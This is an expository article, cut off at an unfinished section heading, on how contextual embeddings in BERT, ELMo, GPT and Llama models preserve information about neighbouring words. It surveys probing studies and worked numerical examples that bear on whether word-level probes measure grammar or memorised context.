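# Information about the whole context in contextual word embeddings, and the problem it poses for word-level probing

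## Contextual embeddings and the practice of probing one word at a time

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or a word missing from the middle of a sentence. Inside the network, each word of the input has a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which the model revises in stages, each time drawing on the vectors of other words. To test whether a model represents some property of a word, such as whether it is the subject of its sentence, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that property from the word's vector alone. Probes supplied much of the early evidence that language models represent grammar, and that evidence depends on an assumption about what a single word's vector can contain.

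### Tokens, embeddings and layers

Before a model processes a text, a separate program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has its own vector. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word type only a static embedding, which is the same in every sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the limitation with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and the same sentence ending in "too wide". The word "it" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and to the road in the second, but its static embedding is the same in both.

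A contextual embedding is the vector that a model computes for a token from the token and its context, so the same word gets a different vector in each new context. Papers on recent models tend to call it a hidden state or an activation. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, compared static and contextual embeddings of the word "play". The nearest neighbours of its static GloVe vector included "playing", "game" and "player", which are different parts of speech and tend to relate to sport. The contextual embedding of "play" in a sentence about a Broadway production was closest to that of "play" in another sentence about theatre, and the one from a baseball report was closest to that of "play" in another sentence about sport.

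Three models recur in the early literature on probing. ELMo, introduced by Peters and colleagues, runs one network over the sentence from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their vectors for each token. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) learns by filling in blanks, using the words on both sides. OpenAI's GPT learns by predicting the next token from the ones before it.

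All three compute their embeddings in layers. The first set of vectors, often labelled layer 0, is static or nearly so, and each later layer uses the vectors from the layer below to produce a new vector for every token. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. A sentence of ten tokens therefore has ten contextual embeddings at every layer, and anyone probing a word's embedding has to choose a layer or combine several.

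### How one word's content gets into another word's vector

BERT and GPT are both transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Each layer has two main parts. A small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, while attention is the only part that moves information between tokens.

Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified version of attention in which the output for token i is a weighted sum of vectors:

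aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, and the weight αᵢⱼ determines how much token j contributes to token i. For each token i, the weights are positive and add up to 1. The model computes new weights for every text, based on how well the vectors match.

Take the phrase "black cat" and suppose that vectors have only three numbers, with black = (0, 2, 1) and cat = (4, 0, 1). Let the token "cat" attend 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the previous token. Then the output for "cat" is

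0.7 × (4, 0, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 2, 1) = (2.8, 0, 0.7) + (0, 0.6, 0.3) = (2.8, 0.6, 1.0)

The second number in the vector for "cat" has changed from 0 to 0.6, all because of "black". If the phrase had been "white cat", with white = (0, −2, 1), the same weights would have given (2.8, −0.6, 1.0). Anyone who knows these three word vectors can now tell from the vector for "cat" alone which colour word came before it, by the sign of the second number.

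The model then adds this output to the vector it started from, through what Vaswani and colleagues call a residual connection, so the result keeps the old content along with the new. For "black cat", leaving aside a rescaling step, the result is (4, 0, 1) + (2.8, 0.6, 1.0) = (6.8, 0.6, 2.0). Repeating the process in further layers carries information between more distant tokens. Suppose that in "black cat sleeps", "sleeps" also attends to the token before it with a weight of 0.3 in both layers. In the first layer, it picks up some of "cat". In the second, it picks up some of a "cat" vector that already includes 0.3 of "black", so "black" reaches "sleeps" with a weight of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, although "sleeps" never attended to it.

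In practice, the model multiplies each vector by learned matrices before summing, so it can pass on some features of a word and hold back others. It does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads (12 per layer in the smaller BERT). A weighted sum does not depend on word order, so Vaswani and colleagues add a vector that encodes position to each token's input. Despite these additions, the basic operation is the same. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention heads as moving information: a head reads from the vector of one token and writes to the vector of another, and what it writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

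ELMo captures context through LSTMs rather than attention. The LSTMs read the sentence one token at a time and carry a running state along, and the vector for a token is the state at that point.

A token's vector can thus contain two kinds of information about its context. Some may be more or less copied from other words, like the trace of "black" in the vector for "cat", and some may be computed, such as a feature marking "cat" as the subject of "sleeps". People who probe for grammar are usually looking for the computed kind.

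### Two-sided and causal models

The direction of attention determines which words can affect a token's vector. In BERT, every token can attend to every other token. In causal models, such as GPT and the large language models that followed it, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The two chicken sentences are identical up to "too", so a causal model has exactly the same vector for "it" in both, at every layer. Any difference in how the model resolves "it" can appear only at "tired" or "wide" or later. BERT's vectors for "it" can differ between the two sentences, because "it" can attend to "tired" or "wide".

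The training task follows from the same choice. A causal model can be trained to predict the next word because its attention excludes that word. Two-sided attention includes it, so Devlin and colleagues instead trained BERT to predict a random 15% of the tokens, most of which they replaced with a mask symbol. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that models like BERT do not generate text and are used mainly for interpretive tasks such as labelling each word, which is also what most probes do.

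### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model over sentences that linguists have annotated and records the embedding and label of each relevant word. The researcher trains the probe on these pairs, keeping the model fixed, and then measures how often the probe is right on sentences that were not in its training data.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, probed for grammatical relations, among other things. In "Atmosphere is always fun", the word "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun", which this style of annotation treats as the head of the sentence. The probe, a small two-layer network, received only the vectors of those two words and was trained to classify the relation between them. With vectors from the smaller BERT, it reached an F1 score of 95.1 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right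 with the share of the right answers it finds). The same kind of probe, trained on BERT's context-free vectors for the same words, scored 80.1. Much of the task can therefore be done by guessing from vocabulary, since some pairs of words rarely stand in more than one relation, and context adds the other 15 points. With vectors from GPT, which uses only the context to the left, the probe scored 94.1.

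Probes differ in how complex a function of the embedding they can compute. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, using learned weights, and picks the label with the highest score. A probe with a hidden layer first computes intermediate values from the embedding and applies a nonlinear function to them, then calculates the scores from the results. The probes in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) have 64 hidden units.

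The difference matters when the answer depends on a combination of features. Suppose one number p in a vector is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, another number q does the same for the verb, and the probe has to detect whether the two agree. A linear probe computes a score up + vq + b, which should be high for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and low for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the two scores that should be high add up to u + v + 2b, and so do the two that should be low, so no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can solve the problem with one unit for "both plural" and one for "both singular", but it is then working out the agreement itself from the p and q in the model's vector.

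This is the usual reason for preferring linear probes. Peters and colleagues trained one to predict parts of speech from ELMo's vectors. Using the first layer, it got 97.3% of the tags right, while systems built for the task scored between 97.3% and 97.8%. They regarded the result as a direct test of ELMo's vectors because a linear classifier "adds only a small amount of model capacity". The argument is reasonable, but a linear probe still adds up evidence from anywhere in the vector, which is enough to predict many labels.

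### One embedding at a time

In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) tested whether BERT represents a sentence's hierarchical structure or only its word order. As safeguards, they limited both the probe's arithmetic and its input. One task was to find the main auxiliary, the "will" in "the cat will sleep". They applied a perceptron, a linear classifier with a yes-or-no output, to each token's embedding separately and took the highest-scoring token as the probe's answer.

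By design, the main auxiliary was also the first auxiliary in all 40,000 training sentences, so a probe could do as well by learning to pick the first auxiliary as by learning to pick the main one. A probe that had learned to pick the first would fail on all 10,000 test sentences, where another auxiliary always came before the main one. In "the cat that can meow will sleep", for example, the main auxiliary is "will", but "can" comes first, inside a relative clause. From layer 6 on, the probes picked the main auxiliary more than 85% of the time with either size of BERT, and with the smaller model they were nearly perfect from layer 4 to layer 11.

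Lin and colleagues credit BERT for the probe's success because the perceptron has access to only one embedding at a time, and so "cannot compute complex contingencies among the representations of multiple words". For example, whether "will" is the main auxiliary depends on the words around it. The probe cannot compare those words, so if it succeeds, BERT must have already compared them and encoded the result in the vector for "will". Word-level probing relies on this assumption, which Kunz and Kuhlmann dispute but describe as standard in the field.

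The other results in *Open Sesame* are more mixed. On finding the subject noun in sentences with compounds, such as "the queen bee can sting", the smaller BERT did almost perfectly in its later layers, while the larger one did worse than chance, which Lin and colleagues could not explain. Both did badly on possessives ("the queen's bee can sting"). Lin and colleagues suspect the token "'s" is responsible, because it can also be a shortened "is", which makes "queen" look like a subject followed by its verb. If so, BERT was relying on local cues there and had no unified analysis of the sentence. A third task was to tell whether a token was the second, third and so on up to the ninth in its sentence. Probes on layers 1 to 3 of the smaller BERT were nearly always right, but from layer 4 on accuracy fell steeply for the later positions. Lin and colleagues conclude that BERT discards word order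 in favour of hierarchy in its higher layers. The drop supports only the weaker claim that a perceptron can no longer recover the position.

Kunz and Kuhlmann attribute the method's popularity to its simplicity and generality. The same few lines of code work for any model that produces a vector per token and for any annotated property. Running the probe on each layer in turn shows where in the network a property becomes available. Restricting the probe to one word also seems to settle the most awkward question about any probe, which is whether it computes the property itself instead of reading it from the embedding. A classifier that received the whole sentence could learn to parse. Tenney and colleagues similarly restricted their probe, so that its only information about the rest of the sentence came from the embeddings of the one or two words or phrases in question. The practice is still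 current. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey from July 2026, counts probing among the core approaches to linguistic competence in large models.

A word's contextual embedding can also contain information about other words in the sentence. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling a transformer's internal vectors "embeddings" partly because they believe these vectors often have space reserved for information about other tokens. This information could let a probe succeed on the main-auxiliary task without using hierarchy. The training data of Lin and colleagues included sentences like "the cat will eat the fish that can swim", in which "can" comes right after "that" and is not the main auxiliary. Suppose the vector for "can" records that the previous word was "that". A perceptron could then learn to give auxiliaries a high score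 and subtract something if "that" came just before. This rule also gives "will" a higher score than "can" in "the cat that can meow will sleep", and a linear probe can apply it to one vector at a time. Whether a probe can use such a rule depends on what else a word's embedding contains, and above all on how exactly it preserves the identity of nearby words.

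## What one word's embedding reveals about its neighbours in BERT, ELMo and GPT

The most direct way to measure how precisely a word's embedding preserves the words around it is to train a probe to identify those words from the embedding. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, devised this neighbouring-word identity task to explain why untrained networks seemed to encode a fair amount of grammar.

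### Random networks and the first identity probes

Zhang and Bowman compared how much LSTMs learn about syntax from four training tasks: predicting words from their context, translating English into German, reproducing the input sentence, and producing a neighbouring sentence. They trained each LSTM on one task, using the same kind of text for all four. They then trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict a word's part of speech and its supertag from its vector. A supertag is one of 1,327 detailed labels that specify how a word combines with the words around it.

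Probes on the networks trained to predict words did best, getting up to 97.0% of parts of speech and 93.1% of supertags right. As a baseline, Zhang and Bowman also probed untrained LSTMs with random weights, and these probes got about 94% and 85% right. Always choosing a word's most common label gets only 89.9% and 71.6% right, so the probes were getting useful information about the context from the untrained networks.

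The advantage disappeared when Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of the annotated sentences. Probes on the best trained network still reached 94.8% accuracy on parts of speech, but those on the random networks fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% that choosing the most common label now gave. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes had been memorising. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe with enough examples can learn to recognise combinations of nearby words and their labels. With few examples, most combinations in the test sentences are new to it.

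To check this, they trained each probe to predict the word at a fixed distance from the word whose vector it received. In "I love NLP", a probe for an offset of −2 receives the vector of "NLP" and should answer "I". The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in a corpus of newspaper text. Probes did better on vectors from the random networks than on those from any trained network.

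Training leads a network to keep some information and drop the rest, which random weights don't do. Zhang and Bowman mention an older technique, reservoir computing, that relies on the same effect by leaving a recurrent network random and training only the classifier that reads its states.

In both trained and random networks, the first layer was better for identifying immediate neighbours, and the second tended to be better for more distant words. This trend continued in random networks of up to four layers, where information about the context was spread more evenly over distance with depth. Since this happens without training, it must be a consequence of stacking layers, each of which receives vectors that already mix several words.

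Zhang and Bowman concluded that trained networks contain real syntactic information. Trained networks are worse than random ones for naming neighbouring words but better for tagging, so memorised neighbours cannot explain their advantage in tagging. Together with the result for small amounts of data, this is a fairly strong argument, but it doesn't cover the most frequent words. The task left out words like "the" and "of" because they occur far more than 1,000 times in a corpus of about 50,000 sentences. These are also the words from which a probe can learn the most about the surrounding grammar, and a trained network might preserve them better than a random one does.

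### Naming the neighbours in BERT and ELMo

Two years later, Kunz and Kuhlmann applied the task to BERT and ELMo, with the common words included. They trained seven probes for each layer, one for every offset from −3 to +3, on 43,124 examples with 8,282 possible answers. The probe for offset 0 predicted the word itself. The table gives the percentage of words the probes predicted correctly, using the best layer for each distance in BERT's case.

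| Word to name | BERT, best layer | ELMo, static layer | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 11.3 | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Next word | 62.3 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 33.7 |
| Two words away | 24.2 | 7.6 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| Three words away | 14.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 |

At layer 0, BERT's vectors contain no information about the other words, and the probes identified neighbours correctly between 6% and 12% of the time. They could achieve this by guessing from the word itself, since "according" is usually followed by "to". Accuracy then rises quickly, peaking at layer 2 for the previous word, layer 3 for the next word, layer 6 for words two away and around layer 5 for words three away. It drops again in the higher layers at every distance. Kunz and Kuhlmann connect the peak for the next word with an attention head in layer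 3 that Kevin Clark and colleagues had found to attend specifically to the next token.

ELMo's embeddings preserve almost equal amounts of information about the previous and next words, as one would expect from its two networks running in opposite directions. BERT has no such built-in symmetry, and its middle layers preserve clearly more information about the next word than about the previous one.

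Even at layer 0, where the vector should identify the word almost completely, the probe for the word itself was only 85% accurate. The probes had 43,124 examples for 8,282 possible answers, or about five per word on average, and many words were probably too rare to learn. Kunz and Kuhlmann treat the 85% as an upper bound for the other distances. BERT's 62.3% for the next word is nearly three quarters of that bound.

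Another reason they call the task a conservative estimate is that a probe may miss the exact neighbour but still recover a similar word, such as a different form of the same verb. The task counts "walks" for "walked" as an error, although the wrong form would be almost as useful for many purposes.

Accuracy counts every occurrence, and a small number of words make up a large share of any English text. A probe could do well on these words and badly on names and rarer nouns, so 62.3% does not mean that the vector identifies most of the vocabulary. But information about common words can be enough to cause a problem for grammar probes. The rule that could solve the main-auxiliary task without hierarchy only has to detect whether the previous word was "that", which is among the most common words in English.

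Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that BERT's training encourages this memorising, because BERT uses the vectors of nearby words to fill in a blank. They did not test the idea, and it can be only part of the explanation. ELMo never fills in blanks, yet a word's immediate neighbours could still be identified from its ELMo embedding 44% of the time. Zhang and Bowman's random LSTMs also retained some context, although they had no training objective. So the architecture alone preserves some information about context, and training affects how much of it stays and in what form.

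### Features of words further away

Words in natural text help predict their neighbours, so when a probe recovers a neighbour's property from a word's embedding, it is hard to tell whether the embedding encodes the context or the probe inferred the property from the word itself. For this reason, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) use artificial sentences in *Spying on your neighbors*. All of them have the same five-word structure, as in "The lawyer questioned the judge", and the probes answer a yes-or-no question about one word using the embedding of another. For example, one task is to tell from the embedding of "questioned" whether the subject is singular or plural.

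For nouns, Klafka and Ettinger tested number, gender ("waiter" or "waitress") and animacy ("turtle" or "car"). For verbs, they tested tense, whether the verb describes an action or a state, and whether its object can become its subject with the verb unchanged. "The warden melted the ice" can become "the ice melted", but "the warden bought the ice" can't become "the ice bought". Each task had 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences.

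They made sure that no word in a sentence revealed the answer about another. In the tasks on number, all verbs were in the past tense, because "questioned" has the same form after "lawyer" and "lawyers". To check these controls, they ran the same probes on static GloVe embeddings. The probes performed at chance on every word except the one whose property they were predicting, so any above-chance accuracy on the other words' contextual embeddings had to come from the context.

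They then probed the last layer of BERT, the last layer of GPT (the original 12-layer model from 2018) and the second layer of ELMo. GPT is a causal model with no access to later words, so probes on its vectors performed at chance on every word before the target. However, the subject's number, gender and animacy were almost perfectly recoverable from every word after the subject noun. BERT and ELMo also preserved the subject's number and animacy strongly on all words, but gender less consistently. BERT's vector for the noun itself revealed gender almost perfectly, but accuracy on the other words was only around 75%. ELMo preserved gender well on the verb and the words after it, and less well on the subject noun.

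Verb features were generally harder to recover than noun features, except for the structural feature that separates "melted" from "bought", which all three models preserved well. In GPT, this feature was easier to recover from the later words than from the verb itself.

Oddly, GPT's vector for the object noun also revealed more about the subject, three words earlier, than about the object itself. Klafka and Ettinger suggest that a left-to-right model may prioritize earlier information. Another possibility is that the last layer mainly serves to predict the next word, and the object's features may not help much with that once the object has appeared.

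The result for the second "the" in these sentences may be the most troublesome for word-level probing. This word belongs to the object and has no grammatical relation to the subject, but its vector revealed the subject's number in all three models. Finding the subject's number in the verb's vector is therefore weak evidence that a model has related the verb to the subject.

Klafka and Ettinger also tested whether their results depended on the words being close together. They lengthened the sentences, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", and found much the same patterns. The main change was in ELMo, whose vector for the object noun now revealed clearly less about the subject's number. They suggest that the robustness over distance may mean the models are sensitive to syntax. But the sentences within a task all follow one template, so a probe could also succeed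 if the vectors simply recorded the features of a noun near the start. Separating the two explanations would require sentences in which the same noun appears in different positions and roles.

### Why a feature can survive when the word does not

Recovering the word itself was much harder. When Klafka and Ettinger's probes had to identify the subject from 30 nouns, their accuracy was far above chance (3.3%) but well below 100%. BERT's vectors preserved the subject's identity about equally well on all words, and GPT's did so from the subject onwards. In ELMo, accuracy dropped sharply on the two determiners and the object noun.

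The verb's vector reveals almost perfectly whether the subject is plural but does not determine which noun it was, partly because identifying the noun takes more information. A yes-or-no feature takes one bit, while picking one of 30 equally likely nouns takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Picking one of 8,282 words would take about 13 bits if they were all equally common.

The size of the differences also matters. Suppose that the first number in a noun's vector is 4 if the noun is plural and −4 if it is singular, and that the second number distinguishes individual nouns, with 0.2 for "lawyer", 0.4 for "judge" and 0.6 for "doctor". If the verb attends to the subject with a weight of 0.1, it picks up

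0.1 × (−4, 0.2) = (−0.4, 0.02) for "lawyer"

0.1 × (−4, 0.4) = (−0.4, 0.04) for "judge"

If the rest of the sentence shifts each number by up to 0.1 in either direction, the first number ends up between −0.5 and −0.3, so it is still clearly negative and the noun clearly singular. The second number could belong to either noun. Learned matrices can sharpen the contrast further by passing on the first number and multiplying the second by zero.

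A probe can also score fairly well on identity from features alone. A vector might preserve three yes-or-no features of the subject perfectly and nothing else about it. The features divide the 30 nouns into eight groups, and the probe can do no better than choose one noun from the right group. If the nouns are equally common, it will be right 8 times out of 30, or 27% of the time, which is eight times better than chance. When it is wrong, it will name a noun that shares all three features with the right one. We would therefore expect a vector that contains several features of a word, but no exact record of it, to give an identity score far above chance and far below 100%.

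Klafka and Ettinger allow that a stronger classifier might be better at identifying neighbouring words. But they think it likely that it is neither practical nor necessary for an embedding to keep the words' exact identities, and that the models encode relevant features more strongly.

This conclusion applies best to the layers Klafka and Ettinger tested. They used the final layers of BERT and GPT and report the same patterns in the second-to-last, but Kunz and Kuhlmann found that BERT encodes a word's neighbours most exactly between layers 2 and 6, and less exactly after that. BERT could well encode neighbouring words fairly exactly in its lower and middle layers and mostly their features near the end. The scores also probably depend in part on how well the probes happened to train. Klafka and Ettinger chose 30 nouns after preliminary tests in which both larger and smaller sets gave lower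 accuracy, although a smaller set should make the task easier.

### How much of a vector belongs to its own word

Word-level probing also assumes that the vector at a word's position still represents that word. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out that many researchers had assumed this without checking, and cite the probing work of Lin and colleagues and of Peters and colleagues as examples.

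To check this for the smaller BERT, they trained a linear map to recover a token's input vector from its contextual embedding. The map succeeded if its output was closer to that token's input vector than to any other in the same text. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time. Even at the last layer, the map succeeded for 93% of tokens.

This task is easier than Kunz and Kuhlmann's because there are only a few dozen candidate tokens instead of thousands of words. BERT's input vectors also include the token's position, so the map might use position to identify the right token. Brunner and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues' position task to argue that position cannot fully explain the map's success, but that task tested only what a perceptron can recover, so position may have helped more than they think.

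Brunner and colleagues also measured how much each input token influences each embedding. Their measure, which they call hidden token attribution, uses gradients, which indicate how much an output changes when an input changes very slightly. For the embedding eⱼ of token j at some layer, the contribution of the input vector xᵢ is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The numerator is the size of the gradient for token i, and the denominator is the sum of these sizes over all tokens in the text. If the gradient sizes for the vector of "sleeps" were 6 for "sleeps" itself, 3 for "cat" and 1 for "black", the contributions would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

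In BERT, a token's median contribution to its own embedding is 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at the last layer. In the first three layers, a token always contributes more to its own embedding than any other token does. This is no longer true of 18% of tokens by layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers. At the last layer, determiners, prepositions and pronouns, which have little meaning of their own, retain less of their original input than nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

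The two measurements show that a small contribution is enough to identify a word. A token that accounts for about a tenth of the influence on its embedding can be recovered 93% of the time, at least from among the tokens of the same text. A neighbour with a modest share of the influence may therefore be recoverable too, and Brunner and colleagues tested this for tokens up to three positions away. The same kind of map recovered neighbours much less often than the token itself, and its success fell with distance and in deeper layers. Success also differed between left and right neighbours, as it did for Kunz and Kuhlmann, although BERT's training treats the two sides alike.

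On average, the nearest tokens contribute the most in every layer, though distant ones contribute a larger share in the later layers. Attention can reach any token in a single step, so BERT must have learned to concentrate on nearby words. Individual words can depart from the average in ways that make grammatical sense. Brunner and colleagues traced a sentence about a business that "doesn't fit the company's long-term growth strategy". The vector for "fit" drew mostly on its immediate surroundings in the early layers and mostly on its object, "strategy", in later ones.

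### How many neighbours a property needs

If an embedding preserves nearby words best, it matters how many of the properties people probe for depend on those words. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) offer some evidence in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*. They probed BERT for 34 classes of meaning, such as whether "Apple" refers to an organisation or a food, and varied the context BERT received from none to 32 words on each side.

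The biggest gains came from the first two to four words on each side, and wider windows helped only marginally. One example sentence begins "The Azande speak Zande", where "Zande" is the language, though the word can also refer to the people. The probe got "Zande" wrong with no context but right with two words on each side, because the window then included "speak".

They found a similar pattern for parts of speech when they trained BERT itself on the task and restricted its attention to a fixed number of words on each side. Accuracy was 88.6% without any context, 97.3% with two words on each side and 97.7% with the whole sentence. However, the restriction applies to each layer separately. With two words on each side, information can travel two words per layer, so after 12 layers it may have come from as far as 24 words away. The experiment on meaning is better evidence that a few neighbours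 are enough, because in that experiment BERT never received the words outside the window.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a crude substitute for BERT's contextual embeddings, the average of the static vectors of all the word pieces in the sentence. For inferring the class of meaning, this average did slightly better than BERT's layer 0. BERT did better from layer 1 onwards, and by layer 11 it led by 0.16 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1. With very wide windows, the average's score fell slightly, while BERT's continued to rise a little. BERT evidently combines the words around a token more selectively than an average does. A probe's accuracy can't show whether BERT's vectors then contain the class of meaning itself, or a well-chosen record of words like "speak" from which the probe can infer the class.

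The result is still a concern for sceptics of probing because, for these classes of meaning, the words that matter most are usually within a few places of the word in question, and its embedding preserves information about those nearby words best.

### Letting the model fill in the blanks

All these experiments except the gradient measurements involve training something on BERT's vectors, so the trained part could be responsible for some of the success. *Reconstruction Probing* (Kim, Khilnani and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using the model's existing ability to fill in masked words.

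Kim and colleagues first run the model on a whole sentence, such as "Buddy chased the cat", and store the vector for "Buddy" at every layer. They then run it on "Buddy" followed by three blanks, replacing the new vector for "Buddy" at each layer with the stored one. Any information about "chased", "the" and "cat" can now come only from the stored vector. They record the probability p that the model assigns to the right word in each blank.

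For comparison, they obtain a probability q for the same word from an input that consists only of blanks and has no information about position. This reflects little more than how common the word is. They measure the gain with the log odds ratio:

ln [ (p / (1 − p)) / (q / (1 − q)) ]

If the probability of "chased" rose from 0.001 to 0.2, for instance, the odds would rise from about 0.001 to 0.25, a factor of 250, and the log odds ratio would be about 5.5.

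Kim and colleagues applied this to 10,000 sentences with the larger BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. The right word was among the ten most likely only 22.1% of the time for BERT, 7.9% for RoBERTa and 8.2% for DistilBERT. Like Klafka and Ettinger, they conclude that embeddings contain something more abstract than the identities of other words.

These figures look much lower than Kunz and Kuhlmann's, but they cover every pair of words in a sentence, however far apart. Here too, the gain fell sharply with distance, and the steepest drop was between words one and two places away. The gain was also larger for pairs with a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, than for unrelated pairs. The two effects are hard to separate, because related words are often next to each other. Gains were especially large in all three models for an auxiliary and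 its verb, as in "is sleeping".

Kim and colleagues then tested how much of the gain came from context. They reran the models on "Buddy" and three blanks, but let them process the word normally, starting from its static embedding and its position. The vector for "Buddy" could no longer contain anything about the original sentence, but the predictions were often as good. For RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the stored contextual vectors generally did not help or even made predictions worse. For BERT, they helped a little with some kinds of pairs, such as two pieces of the same word. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gain to the static and positional embeddings. A model can guess "grand" from "prix" even if the vector for "prix" contains no information about "grand", and the stored vector did worst on common pairs like this. It helped most when the visible token was ambiguous. Of the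 100 cases in which it helped BERT the most, 52 involved predicting an apostrophe from a fragment such as "m" or "re", which might come from "I'm" or "we're".

This seems to contradict Kunz and Kuhlmann, whose probes for the next word improved from about 12% on BERT's static vectors to 62.3% at layer 3. Kim and colleagues warn that their own procedure may be the cause, since a contextual vector surrounded by blanks is unlike anything in the models' training, and the mismatch may add noise.

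BERT's training suggests a further reason. When BERT has to fill in a blank, the missing word is usually absent from the input, so no other token's vector can contain a trace of it. When the word is present, it has its own vector, and BERT rarely has to predict it. Training therefore gives BERT little practice at recovering a word's identity from another word's vector, whereas a probe can learn to do this from tens of thousands of examples. The two methods may both be right, in that the lower and middle layers contain a good deal of information about neighbouring words that BERT makes little use of when it fills in blanks.

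## Where large language models keep information about earlier words

The experiments so far used models that are small by current standards, and BERT and ELMo use the words on both sides of a token. Today's large language models are causal, so a token's vector can only contain traces of the words before it. The vectors in models with billions of parameters still contain these traces, but probes can recover them much more easily from some tokens and layers than from others.

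### Tokens that lose track of their neighbours

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of the neighbouring-word identity task to two of Meta's open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Earlier research had found that a model's factual knowledge about the Space Needle sits mainly in the vector for "le", the last token of the name. Feucht and colleagues wanted to know whether the vector for the last token of a name also stores the name's other tokens, for example whether the vector for "Wars" in "Star Wars" contains a record of "Star".

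For each layer, they trained one linear probe for every offset from −3 to +1, using 428,000 tokens of varied text. Each probe predicts a token from the model's whole vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 and 128,000 for Llama 3). The correct token is often only part of a word. For example, Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on 5,063 factual statements that Llama-2-7b completes correctly, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". At the last token of the subject, the probes' accuracy for both that token and the preceding ones dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. They call this effect token erasure, and also found it at the last token of names in Wikipedia articles and of ordinary words that the model splits into pieces. Llama-3-8b behaved similarly.

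When the subject was a single token, however, its vector preserved the previous token almost perfectly, better than tokens outside the subject did. The erasure therefore depends on whether the token completes a longer unit, not on whether it is part of the subject.

Feucht and colleagues doubt that the result comes from too few names in the probes' training text, because the probes would then also have done worse on the first and middle tokens of names. They also counted how often the test sequences occurred in that text and found those from names about as rare as the others. But each probe applies the same weights to every token at its layer. If Llama stored "Star" in the vector for "Wars" in an unusual form, a probe that had learned mostly from other tokens would miss it, though one trained only on the last tokens of names might find it. "Erasure" can only mean that these probes no longer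 read the token, since *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different inputs almost surely lead to different vectors.

### The whole in place of its pieces

Feucht and colleagues suggest the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. The meaning of "northeastern" can't be worked out from "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so the model must have learned the meaning of the combination. They think models learn an implicit vocabulary of such units in training, including names and idioms like "break a leg", and look them up in the early layers, after which the pieces are less useful.

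To find these units, they devised an erasure score for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q:

ψ = [ δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n)

The index t runs over the tokens of the sequence, and i over the offsets −1 and −2. The term δ(t, i) is the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability the probe gives to the correct token at offset i from t. The sign s is +1 if that token is in the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. A sequence therefore scores high if the probe gets worse between these layers at predicting earlier tokens within the sequence, but not at predicting tokens before it.

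Suppose that in the phrase "the film Star Wars", the probability of "Wars" in its own vector drops by 0.9, that of "Star" by 0.8 and that of "film" by 0.2, while in the vector for "Star", the probabilities of "film" and "the" each drop by 0.1. Then "Star Wars" scores (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 5 = 0.26.

Feucht and colleagues used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into units. For Llama-2-7b, this produced about 1,800 recurring sequences, 44.9% of which were split words or names, such as "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota". For Llama-3-8b, it produced about 900, only 5% of which were split words or names. Llama-3-8b's larger vocabulary already contains more whole words, and many of its sequences were longer expressions like "gold medalists". The method also missed most of the split words and names in the articles, so erasure is at best a tendency with many exceptions.

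More recent evidence supports the idea that models assemble whole words. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes a test in which models received text as single characters. The models' hidden states still contained many of the whole-word tokens, with recovery scores between 51.1 and 96.8 across models and datasets. These scores may be too high, because the measure counts a word even if it appears at the wrong place in the text.

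### Determiners and punctuation

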